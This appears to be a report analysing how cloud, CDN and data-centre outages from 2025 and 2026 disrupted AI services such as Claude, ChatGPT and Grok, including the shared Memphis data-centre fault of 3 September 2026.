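Cloudflare also published the causes of two smaller incidents from around the start of the year. On 22 January, an automated error in routing policy made a router in Miami announce routes to networks that should not have received them. In the other incident, a change to Cloudflare's public DNS service altered the order of records in its replies, which stopped some devices from looking up addresses.

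Amazon's CDN, CloudFront, failed on 10 February. *Change Propagation Delays* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, shows that some DNS servers wrongly replied that certain addresses did not exist. The errors lasted from 20:20 to 21:55 UTC, and AWS first acknowledged them after 55 minutes. Engineers ended the errors by removing the affected servers from service, but some types of customer configuration change were slow to take effect until after 04:00. AWS wrote that it had found the root cause but did not say what it was.

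IsDown's *AWS CloudFront Outage (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists Claude among more than 20 services that had problems at the same time, but notes that some of them may not depend on CloudFront directly. Anthropic is an AWS customer, so a link is plausible, but without an account of what caused Claude's problems, the timing could be a coincidence.

The evidence is weaker still for the joint outage of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026. Some commentators blamed Cloudflare, but *美国AI服务发生大规模“宕机”事件 ChatGPT、Claude、Grok均受影响* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, found only two limited faults on Cloudflare's status page. One affected some connections to its storage service, and the other gave some users the wrong location.

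CDN companies can also be affected by failures at other companies. A Google Cloud outage disrupted Cloudflare in June 2025. During the CloudFront failure, Akamai, a rival CDN company, posted AWS's updates on the status page of its own login product under the title *AWS Operational DNS Issues*.

A CDN's control plane can also fail while its data plane keeps working. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and API had errors for more than two hours. According to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026), Cloudflare reported that the fault did not affect its delivery of stored files or its security features. Customers may have had trouble changing their settings while visitors to their sites noticed nothing.

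### How concentrated the CDN market is

During Cloudflare's November outage, Chapple described the failure as 20% of the internet going down at once. That figure is a share of websites, so a tiny blog counts as much as ChatGPT, and other ways of counting give different results.

W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* counts websites that use a reverse proxy, a server (such as a CDN's) that receives requests on a site's behalf. *Requests via CDN* (2026) counts the requests that browsers make while loading pages, based on phone data from about 190,000 sites. *Main CDN* (2026), from the same survey, counts sites by the CDN that delivers the page itself.

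| Source | What it counts | Cloudflare's share |
|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, August 2026 | All websites | 24.7% |
| W3Techs, August 2026 | Websites with a known reverse proxy | 84.4% |
| *Requests via CDN*, second quarter of 2026 | Requests on sampled sites | 22% |
| *Main CDN*, second quarter of 2026 | Sampled sites, by delivery of the page itself | 13% |

Cloudflare's share of requests is probably higher than its share of main pages because many pages that come straight from their origin server still load scripts or images through a CDN. Its lead over rivals also depends on the measure. At the end of 2025, W3Techs (2025) found CloudFront on 1.6% of websites, Fastly on 0.9% and Akamai on 0.8%. In the sample of requests, Fastly had 6% and CloudFront 5%.

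Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports 332,466 paying customers at the end of 2025, including 4,298 large customers that provided 73% of revenue. None of these figures measures how many people lose a service when Cloudflare fails.

Surveys can also miss backup CDNs. HTTP Archive, which analyses popular websites, identifies CDNs mainly from DNS records and HTTP response headers. It warns that a single request cannot show whether a site splits its traffic among several CDNs. A site with a backup CDN could therefore appear to depend entirely on its main one.

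No published study appears to measure which CDNs AI services use or how much of their traffic each one carries. *MINT* (2026) comes fairly close. It sends real users' prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and other models over wired, Wi-Fi and 5G connections and records the resulting traffic, but its purpose is to model network load rather than identify CDNs. Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Investor Day 2025 summary* cites Cloudflare's figure of more than 1,300 AI companies building on its platform, but they may use it for storage or computing instead of content delivery. The best public evidence is AI companies' supplier lists and outages like the one in November 2025.

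### Research since the Dyn attack

Researchers became interested in websites' shared suppliers after an October 2016 attack on Dyn, which ran DNS for many well-known sites. The attackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to flood Dyn with traffic, which made many of those sites unreachable. *No Time for Downtime* (2022) cites earlier research that raised the possibility that the attackers were also targeting Sony's PlayStation network.

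Kashaf and colleagues studied how far the 100,000 most popular websites in 2020 relied on outside companies for DNS, CDNs and the certificates that prove a site's identity. According to *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021), which summarises their results, between 78% and 97% of the sites depended on an outside provider, and the three largest providers served between 50% and 70% of all the sites.

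The 2021 study extended this work to 15,774 popular sites, viewed from 50 countries. The share of sites that depended on an outside provider varied widely between countries, from 15% to 80%, and the market was highly concentrated in every country. The 2021 study looked at regionally popular sites instead of the global top 100,000, so its results are not evidence that dependence fell after 2020. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how AI services compare with other sites.

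Relying on an outside provider is more dangerous when a site has no alternative, a situation researchers call a *critical dependency*. A site with two DNS companies can survive the loss of one. DNS also has some protection because the servers that look up addresses keep copies of recent answers and retry failed requests. Research cited in *No Time for Downtime* found that these measures can hide up to 90% of DDoS attacks on DNS from users, although the retries put more load on the servers under attack. Stored copies protect a chatbot much less when its CDN fails, because each new question has to reach the chatbot before it can answer.

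Some of Dyn's customers reacted quickly to the attack, and Dyn's market share fell from 10% to 7.5% within a month. After Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025, its share of websites rose from 20.9% at the end of December to 24.7% the following August, according to W3Techs. W3Techs counts so many small sites that this rise could hide departures by large customers, but the figures give no sign of a general move away from Cloudflare.

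## Failures of cloud control systems

Cloud providers design their data centres to contain local accidents. Regions are far apart, and each usually contains several *availability zones* with their own buildings and power supplies. A fire in one zone or a flood in one region should therefore leave the others working.

Some information has to be the same everywhere, though. If a company dismisses an employee and closes their account, data centres on every continent must reject that account, preferably within seconds. Identity services check accounts, quota services check how much of the cloud a customer may use, naming services (mainly DNS) let programs find each other, and configuration services distribute settings. These services are all part of the control plane. When one returns wrong information, working machines can reject valid requests or lose contact with each other.

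A provider may run a separate copy of a control service in each region but send every copy the same data, so one bad entry can break them all. Programs in many regions may also depend on a service that runs in only one region. The major outages at Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft's Azure in 2025 involved both kinds of dependency.

| Cloud | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | What failed first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
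| Google Cloud | 12 June, 17:49 | 12 June, 20:49 | Quota checks | Worldwide |
| AWS | 20 October, 06:48 | 20 October, 21:20 | Naming | Northern Virginia, with some effects elsewhere |
| Azure | 29 October, 15:41 | 30 October, 00:05 | Configuration | Worldwide |

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Requests to Google Cloud's APIs pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, but quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied each policy change to all the regional databases within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report on how this arrangement failed.

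On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but this gradual release never tested it because the code ran only when a policy triggered it, and no policy did yet. The code could not handle a missing value. It had an emergency off switch but no *feature flag*, a setting that would have let engineers turn the check on in a few places first.

At about 17:45 UTC on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide. Every copy of Google's Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Customers' requests failed because Service Control could not authorise them. Cloudflare's outage five months later exposed a similar weakness. Both companies released software gradually but sent data everywhere at once.

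Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used the off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database. Engineers slowed the restarts and moved some of the database traffic, but the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

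The outage's end time depends on how recovery is measured. According to Google's first report, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), every region except us-central1 had recovered by 19:48 UTC, and the incident ended at 20:49. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) shows that Google's incident notice stayed open for almost seven and a half hours, probably because some products recovered slowly. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the company's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

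CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* reported that Google listed its AI platform, Vertex AI, among the affected products. Among Google's AI customers, the evidence is strongest for Anthropic. IsDown's *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status notes, shows that the company started investigating errors at 18:23 UTC and blamed Google Cloud 18 minutes later. Users could not upload images or files, but Anthropic expected most text-only requests to work. This suggests that Claude's uploads depended on Google while at least some of its models could run without it. But the separation was incomplete, since at 19:20 Anthropic reported more errors on requests to all its models. It declared the incident over at 20:55.

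OpenAI had a narrower problem: customers had trouble logging in through single sign-on and some other methods, according to IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025). OpenAI attributed this to "multiple external internet providers" without naming them. These could have included Google, Cloudflare or a login company that depended on either, so the problem was likely linked to Google, but exactly how is unknown.

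VentureBeat reported problems that day at other AI services, including Character AI, the coding tools Replit and Windsurf, and Weights & Biases, which developers use to track model training. AWS said its AI platforms, Bedrock and SageMaker, stayed up, although users had reported AWS problems on Downdetector. Neither platform needs Google's Service Control to authorise requests. AWS also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, so a business with a Bedrock account could probably still use the model while Anthropic's own API was returning errors.

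### A hidden dependency between Cloudflare and Google

The Google outage also stopped several Cloudflare products. In *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, Hartman and Desai (2025) blamed an unnamed outside cloud provider, which a Cloudflare spokesperson identified to VentureBeat as Google Cloud.

The link was Workers KV, a storage service that many Cloudflare products use for settings, login information and web files. The service relied on a central store, part of which was on Google Cloud, for any data that a data centre had not already copied. This single point of failure was not apparent because Workers KV keeps copies of popular data in Cloudflare's data centres around the world and runs independently in each one. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed during the outage, which lasted around two and a half hours.

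Cloudflare's AI products depended on this store. Workers AI, which runs models for customers, uses it to route requests, and every inference request failed. AI Gateway, which sits between a customer's software and models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had errors on up to 97% of requests. Customers who used the gateway to reach several model makers would have lost most of that traffic, even to makers whose services were working.

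The outage also affected Cloudflare Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications. Access rejected every login that required a user's identity because it denies entry when it cannot read its policies. For Turnstile, the company's bot check, Cloudflare's engineers instead turned off calls to the failed systems so that visitors could get through. This potentially allowed an attacker to reuse a valid token.

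The outage did not directly affect Cloudflare's DNS, stored web pages or main proxy, so a website that used only those products could stay up. A few were still affected because devices repeatedly trying to register with Cloudflare overloaded several locations, including São Paulo and Atlanta, where some ordinary web traffic was slow or failed.

According to Robinson and Trautmann's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, Workers KV originally stored everything with two outside cloud companies and could work when either was down. Keeping the two copies consistent became difficult as traffic grew, and one provider had frequent errors, so Cloudflare moved to a single provider earlier in 2025. It knew this was riskier but intended it as a temporary step towards its own storage. When that provider failed in June, engineers could not quickly bring the other one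 back because the equipment for the old arrangement was gone and the code no longer worked properly. Cloudflare has since put all the data on its own infrastructure.

A business that ran its software on Google Cloud and used Cloudflare Access for logins had two suppliers, but one fault stopped both. If each supplier worked 99.9% of the time and their failures were independent, both would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. On 12 June alone, their disruptions overlapped for more than two hours.

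ThousandEyes used this case to illustrate how an outage can start with a supplier's supplier. Customers could hardly have seen the risk in advance. They might learn from a supplier list that Cloudflare uses Google, but not which Cloudflare products stop working without it, or that Cloudflare had given up its second storage provider a few months earlier. In the fault trees described earlier, the Google failure would belong under both suppliers, and a customer who left it out would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both.

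### AWS, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS's customers use and many of AWS's own services depend on. DynamoDB runs behind a very large and changing group of load balancers, so software automatically updates its addresses in DNS.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this software works. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use. Programs called Enactors copy the plans into DNS. AWS ran three Enactors in three different availability zones, so that losing one would not stop the updates. The fault was a *race condition*, an error that occurs only when two processes act in an unlucky order:

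1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and then suffered unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The faster Enactor began its routine deletion of very old plans and deleted the one that had just come into use.

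The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the Northern Virginia region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. AWS had added several Enactors to protect DynamoDB against a broken machine, but having more than one also exposed it to timing errors between them.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 06:48 UTC. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 09:25. Customers could connect again by 09:40. This first stage was a common-mode failure because everything in the region that needed a new connection to DynamoDB was cut off at once. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

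The DynamoDB outage also disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. The system that manages EC2's physical servers must renew a temporary claim, or lease, on each server before it can start new virtual machines there. Renewals required DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and retries added to the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 11:14 engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system, and by 12:28 it had leases for every server.

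New virtual machines then started but could not always communicate, because another system had a backlog of network settings to send them. Health checks on machines without these settings alternately failed and passed, so AWS's load balancers repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. Engineers turned off the automatic removals at 16:36. New virtual machines were working normally by 20:50. The last of the main services recovered at 21:20, nearly twelve hours after the end of the original DNS fault, which had lasted less than three hours.

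Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI model on a fixed group of machines can keep answering requests during such a failure if it does not need DynamoDB or an affected load balancer. A service that adds machines every morning to meet demand may run short of capacity.

The fault in Virginia also affected other regions, where some customers had trouble logging in to AWS's management console. Users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with one type of credential anywhere in the world, because Redshift's software looked up user groups through an identity service in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate customers. The site could handle an account system that returned no response, but this one returned incorrect responses.

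Five of the six major events between November 2020 and October 2025 on AWS's list of public reports were in its Northern Virginia region. This does not prove that the region is less reliable per machine, since a fault in a heavily used region is more likely to be large enough for AWS to report.

Perplexity, an AI search company, had the clearest link to the outage. It noticed errors on its website at 06:54 UTC, six minutes after DynamoDB failed, and attributed them to AWS, according to IsDown's *An issue affecting the stability of the website has been detected* (2025). Its site had trouble again from 15:53, while AWS's load balancers were malfunctioning, and Perplexity linked that to AWS too, according to a second IsDown page with the same title.

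The evidence that the AWS outage affected ChatGPT is weaker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it did, but the notice in IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025) mentions only problems with logging in and receiving text-message codes, and gives no cause. OpenAI reported recovery at 09:43, three minutes after DynamoDB was fully back, so a link is plausible. People who were already logged in may not have noticed a problem.

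Claude's website also went down that day, apparently for a different reason, although someone comparing only the times of the two outages would have blamed AWS. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) shows that the company began investigating at 18:04, while AWS was still recovering, and had resolved the problem by 18:12. Anthropic blamed a faulty deployment of its own edge proxy, the software that receives users' requests, and reversed the deployment.

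### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Nine days later, a bad configuration disabled Azure Front Door, Microsoft's CDN and the entry point to many of its own services. Front Door delivers customers' changes to more than 200 locations, normally within 5 to 10 minutes. Unlike Cloudflare's fastest channels at the time, it had a protection system that sent each change to a few locations first, checked them for errors and delays, and continued only if they were healthy. After a successful rollout, the system saved the configuration as "last known good" for use in an emergency.

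Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a series of customer changes, handled by two versions of the control-plane software, produced configuration data that Front Door's servers could not process safely. The data passed every check, and the servers loaded it and kept working. They crashed later, in a background clean-up step, because of a bug in how they tracked which old settings were still in use. By then the faulty data had reached the whole network and become part of the "last known good" copy.

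InfoQ's early account, *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), gives a different explanation, quoting Microsoft's first review as saying that a software defect let the change bypass the safety checks. Tiwari and colleagues' account is later and more detailed, so it is probably more reliable. The two explanations call for different repairs. If a change skips a check, engineers need to enforce the check, but if the change passes, they need a check that waits long enough to detect delayed effects.

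Engineers had caused a smaller Front Door outage on 9 October by bypassing the protection system during a manual clean-up, after it had blocked some faulty data. Microsoft estimated the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

The outage on 29 October ran from 15:41 UTC to 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). At 17:26 engineers moved Azure's management portal off Front Door so that customers could reach it. They blocked further changes at 17:30 and started restoring an earlier configuration at 17:40. Recovery was slow because the crash had stopped the main process on each server, so the servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations. The reloading took about four and a half hours.

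LatestLY reported that the services Microsoft restored included Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's live updates, lists the identity service Entra ID and the data platform Azure Databricks among the affected products. The list omits Azure OpenAI, which businesses use to run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft warned that the list was incomplete. Azure OpenAI may have stayed up because requests to its models did not pass through Front Door, though Microsoft has not confirmed this. Neither InfoQ nor Tiwari and colleagues mention any effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

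Customers whose own servers were healthy could get around the failure. During the outage, Microsoft suggested using Traffic Manager, another of its products, to send users directly to those servers.

### Control failures in 2026

Azure OpenAI failed in one region, Sweden Central, from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* traces the incident to a service that looks up information about customers' accounts. Azure OpenAI needs this information before it can handle a request. Other internal services normally keep copies of it, but a planned update to one of them erased its copies during the busiest part of the day. Two bugs then made most lookups skip the remaining copies, and traffic to the account service rose to about 20 times its normal level.

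The account service ran out of network connections, and its health checks prolonged the failure. Each instance of the service had to connect to a database to count as healthy. The database was working, but overloaded instances could not reach it, so an automatic system kept restarting them. Every restart left fewer instances to handle the load. Engineers spent hours adding instances, memory and processing power to little effect. At 15:40 they removed the database connection from the health check, and service recovered within 18 minutes.

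Some Azure OpenAI customers let Microsoft send their requests to models in several regions, while others require a single region. Customers using several regions may have avoided part of the disruption, but Microsoft does not say how much.

On 30 September, a different control-plane failure spread across 33 Azure regions. Microsoft had temporarily held back operating-system updates for a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to the cloud. When the hold expired, many gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and all of them requested their settings. An earlier software change had made each request slower to process, so the control plane could not keep up. The incident lasted from 20:30 to 02:15 UTC and mainly stopped customers from managing their networks.

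Some customers also lost ExpressRoute, Microsoft's private connection between a company's premises and Azure. Its gateways come in redundant groups, and updates are supposed to restart one while another carries the traffic. But a restarted gateway was marked healthy before it had recovered its routes, so the update moved on to its partner, leaving both unable to direct traffic. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways fell back on locally stored settings and reconnected. Front Door's emergency copy had been less useful a year earlier because the faulty data had overwritten it. Microsoft did not name any AI service among those affected by the gateway incident.

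A control plane can also spread a physical fault. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google Cloud's London region lost power. According to Google Cloud, the other two zones still had power, but customers there also had errors. Google said this was mainly because work moving out of the failed zone filled the spare capacity in the other two, and because control systems for the whole region kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for replies. Some failovers of AlloyDB, a Google database, started up to 95 minutes late because the notifications that trigger them were delayed.

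The main disruption in London lasted from 06:00 to 12:08 UTC. Google's list of affected products includes Vertex AI Workbench, a tool for developing AI models, but no outside AI companies. A smaller Google failure in July 2025 also began with equipment. During planned work in the us-east1 region, someone disconnected the active network switch serving the control plane, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The resulting errors lasted for up to two hours.

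### Which AI companies rent from which cloud

Datamation's *Microsoft Azure Meltdown Exposes Critical Cloud Risk* put AWS at about 32% of the global cloud market and Azure at 23% in October 2025. These figures are more than a year old and cover all types of customers, so they are a poor measure of how much AI traffic a failure at either company would stop.

Supplier lists and status notices provide better but incomplete evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from all three clouds that failed in 2025, and Perplexity's notices show that it depends on AWS. Google and Microsoft run their own AI products on the clouds they rent to rivals, so one control failure can affect both. Google's failure in June 2025 affected both Vertex AI and Claude.

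OpenAI's contracts have changed quickly. VentureBeat noted that its agreement to use Google Cloud became public only days before the June outage. OpenAI was probably not yet running much of ChatGPT there, which fits the limited problems it reported. A similar outage now could affect more of its computing.

Renting from several clouds protects an AI service only if each cloud can run everything the service needs. For example, if OpenAI's central database still depends on Azure, a failure in Azure's control system could disrupt ChatGPT even if the models on other clouds kept working.

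## Rival AI companies in the same data centres

Engineers can often end a control-system failure by restoring an earlier setting, but a data centre that loses electricity stays down until someone restores the supply. Since May 2026, the competing AI companies SpaceX and Anthropic have both relied on data centres that SpaceX owns in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, rents some of the sites' capacity to Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 3 September an outage in Memphis disrupted Grok, and Claude failed at almost the same time.

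### Power, cooling, network and building

Electricity reaches a data centre through one or more substations, which lower the voltage, then travels through cables and switches to the racks that hold the chips. A broken power supply in one rack stops a few machines, while a fault at a substation can stop the whole site. If the owner has installed enough batteries and generators, the batteries normally cover the first minutes of a power cut and the generators then take over.

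A single substation can supply most of a data centre's grid power. MLGW, the public utility in Memphis, reported in 2025 that SpaceX's first large site there, Colossus 1, took 8 megawatts (MW) from an existing substation and 142 MW, about 95% of its grid power, from a new one that the company had paid for. The company had asked for another 150 MW, and MLGW (2025) said in a May update that a further substation was under construction to deliver it.

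Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A cluster that draws 300 MW gives off about as much heat as 200,000 household heaters of 1.5 kW each. If the pumps or chillers stop, the chips must slow down or switch off within minutes, even though they still have power. Cooling equipment runs on electricity, so a power fault can also stop the cooling if the backup supply covers only the computers.

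A site also needs network cables to the outside world, and losing them makes thousands of working machines unreachable. Fires, floods and building work can damage power, cooling and cables together. One excavator can cut two power feeds that run through the same trench, even if the wiring diagram shows them as separate.

A power failure can stop an AI service even if it has copies of its data elsewhere. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at one of Microsoft's Azure data centres disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Sora for several hours. OpenAI kept copies of its databases in other regions, but it reported that switching to them required manual work by the cloud provider. Until the switch was made, models in other buildings were of little use because they depended on the unavailable data.

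### Why GPU clusters are hard to move or duplicate

A large AI service is harder to move to another city than an ordinary website, which mostly requires copying files and renting a few servers. The AI service needs many thousands of scarce chips, and suppliers rarely leave that many idle. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's database of data centres, puts the site's cost at $12.9 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 276,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A standby duplicate would cost about as much again and sit idle until something broke. It would also need its own 340 MW of electricity for computing, and a utility may have to build a substation to supply that much.

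Companies can avoid paying for a full duplicate by spreading work over several sites and keeping spare capacity at each. A company with two equal sites must keep half its total capacity free to survive the loss of either one, while a company with five needs to keep only a fifth free. But if the company with five sites is using 95% of its capacity when it loses one, the other four can supply only 80%, so it must turn away about 16% of requests.

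Spare capacity is hard to keep when demand exceeds supply. Before Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it rationed use of Claude with five-hour limits and caps at peak times, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The deal let Anthropic raise those limits. It makes sense for a company in that position to use new chips to serve more customers, but this leaves fewer in reserve if a site fails.

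Training a model is harder to divide between sites than running one. The chips in a large training job repeatedly exchange results, and all of them may have to wait for the slowest connection. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other sites more than 10 miles away. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays on the links and mismatched chips caused problems. Ageing network equipment made the delays worse. Distance alone adds some delay, since a signal in optical fibre takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles, compared with half a microsecond for 100 metres inside a building.

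Inference is easier to spread across sites because each site can run its own complete copy of a model. If one site fails, engineers can send new requests to others that have spare capacity and already hold the model in a form that suits their chips. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a network fault on 26 and 27 March that disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs Claude. Engineers moved the affected work to healthy infrastructure, and service was back to normal by 9:30 a.m. Pacific time on the second day. Anthropic did not name either location.

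### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, and the combined AI business is now called SpaceXAI. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected to start using it within a month.

The arrangement surprised some observers because the two companies compete. Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a larger site nearby. Bloomberg gave a less flattering reason, which was trouble with linking the sites. Both could be true, because a building that works badly as one third of a training cluster may work well for a tenant who uses it alone.

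Constantin gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of what the whole site cost, so the rent may also cover capacity elsewhere. In June, Willison (2026) updated *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* to report that Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2 and that Google had bought capacity from the same owner. Public reports do not make clear where Google's capacity is or whether Google uses it for its chatbot, Gemini.

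After Anthropic moved into Colossus 2 as well, a single fire there could reduce capacity for both Anthropic and Grok. While Anthropic had Colossus 1 to itself and Grok ran elsewhere, a fire in either building would have affected only one of them. The two sites would still have shared an owner, its staff and possibly some power lines.

Shortly after the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX, which owns the machines, reserved the right to reclaim the computing capacity "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's post does not show what the contract allows or how much notice SpaceX would have to give. If SpaceX used such a right, Claude would lose capacity while Grok kept running. A business with both chatbots would still have Grok, so this would not be a common-mode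 failure.

The sites had a poor record before September. 凤凰网's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026) summarises an article The Information published on 1 September, two days before the outage. Four people familiar with the early sites said some had run for months without backup cooling or power because the company wanted to build quickly. The data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi still had reliability problems. Musk had recently replaced several of the managers responsible, partly with people from the rocket and satellite businesses.

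*SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a later summary by 杨, reports that the company put 100,000 GPUs into operation at its first site in 122 days, partly by having crews lay pipes, power lines and network cables in the same area at the same time. When the first two sites opened, they had only a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so a single broken device could stop a whole cluster. Because of frequent power cuts in the early days, researchers had to put projects aside for hours and lost some training progress. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they fit SpaceX's decision to add backup equipment and test sites more thoroughly before opening them.

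### The outages of 3 September 2026

The companies and the press gave times in three time zones. The table shows them all in Pacific time, which in September is seven hours behind UTC and three hours behind New York.

| Pacific time | Event on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic writes that it has identified the cause |
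| 7:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 8:25 | All but two of the affected Claude models have recovered |
| 9:06 | Anthropic announces a fix for the remaining errors |
| 9:15 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 10:07 | Grok's outage ends |

Claude had errors for 2 hours and 53 minutes. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, includes a list of the affected models that Anthropic called exhaustive. All were from the larger Mythos, Fable and Opus families, and none were from the smaller Sonnet and Haiku families. An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that an "infrastructure issue" had caused a partial outage of the website, the API and two products for coding and office work. The company has not publicly said which infrastructure failed. The next day, *Pannes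 quasi simultanées chez Claude, ChatGPT et Grok* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to comment.

Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, the longest of the three, and affected its website, mobile apps, API and the version built into the social network X. SpaceXAI said the cause was an outage at its "Memphis compute center". It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name.

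OpenAI blamed a routing error, which kept some people out of ChatGPT and Codex for 34 minutes. Xinhua noted that OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors. This helps explain why reports disagree about how long all three services were down together. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated an overlap of 93 minutes, measured from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's outage. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes. Claude and Grok were both disrupted for 2 hours and 46 minutes.

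Many people suspected a large cloud or CDN, but the suppliers' own records gave little support for this. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Cloudflare said that its services were "operating normally" and that reports to the contrary were wrong. Its status page showed only two limited faults (see the section on CDNs). Notebookcheck, a technology site, found that many articles blamed Azure's East US region, but Microsoft's official history had no entry for that region that day. AWS and Google Cloud did not report an outage either.

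Some users also complained about Gemini. Google did not confirm a fault, and CircleID found no matching event in the service history of Google's cloud. Complaints alone are weak evidence of a fault, since people who read that every chatbot is down may blame the chatbot for a slow answer or a bad connection.

None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed post-mortem since. Their short statements leave three explanations to test: a shared fault in Memphis, users moving from one service to another, and coincidence. The explanation may vary between pairs of services.

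### A shared fault in Memphis

SpaceXAI confirmed that a data centre fault in Memphis caused Grok's outage. Anthropic also rents computers in Memphis from the same owner, and Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's outage. The apology to "compute partners" is evidence that the fault affected at least one outside customer, and Anthropic is the largest known. Anthropic's phrase "infrastructure issue" is consistent with a data centre failure, but also with many other faults.

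According to 杨, who drew on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, building work accidentally affected a power line and cut off the Memphis site. 杨 added that, according to SpaceX, the failure took some Grok models offline and affected customers such as Anthropic and Google. This is the most direct published link between Memphis and Claude, but it is second-hand. SpaceXAI named no customers in its public apology, so a reporter may have supplied the names Anthropic and Google.

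The pattern of Claude's errors is also consistent with the loss of one site. A failed CDN or login service would probably have disrupted every model, but Anthropic's list of affected models did not include its smaller ones. A power cut in Memphis would produce this pattern if Anthropic ran its larger models partly in Memphis and its smaller ones elsewhere, but so would a bug in software that only the larger models use.

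Claude's recovery can support either view. Most of the affected Claude models were working again by 8:25 and the rest by 9:16, while Grok stayed down until 10:07. Anthropic may have avoided waiting for Memphis by moving requests to other suppliers, as it moved work between sites in March. Power may also have returned to different buildings at different times. But if Claude's fault had nothing to do with Memphis, there would be no reason to expect the two services to recover together.

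The Memphis explanation leaves unclear where the fault happened. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok should not have been running there, and a fault inside that building would not explain Grok's outage. A fault could have hit both companies directly only if it was in Colossus 2, where both have capacity, or in something that serves more than one site, such as a power line. The report of a damaged line makes this plausible, but it does not identify which buildings lost power.

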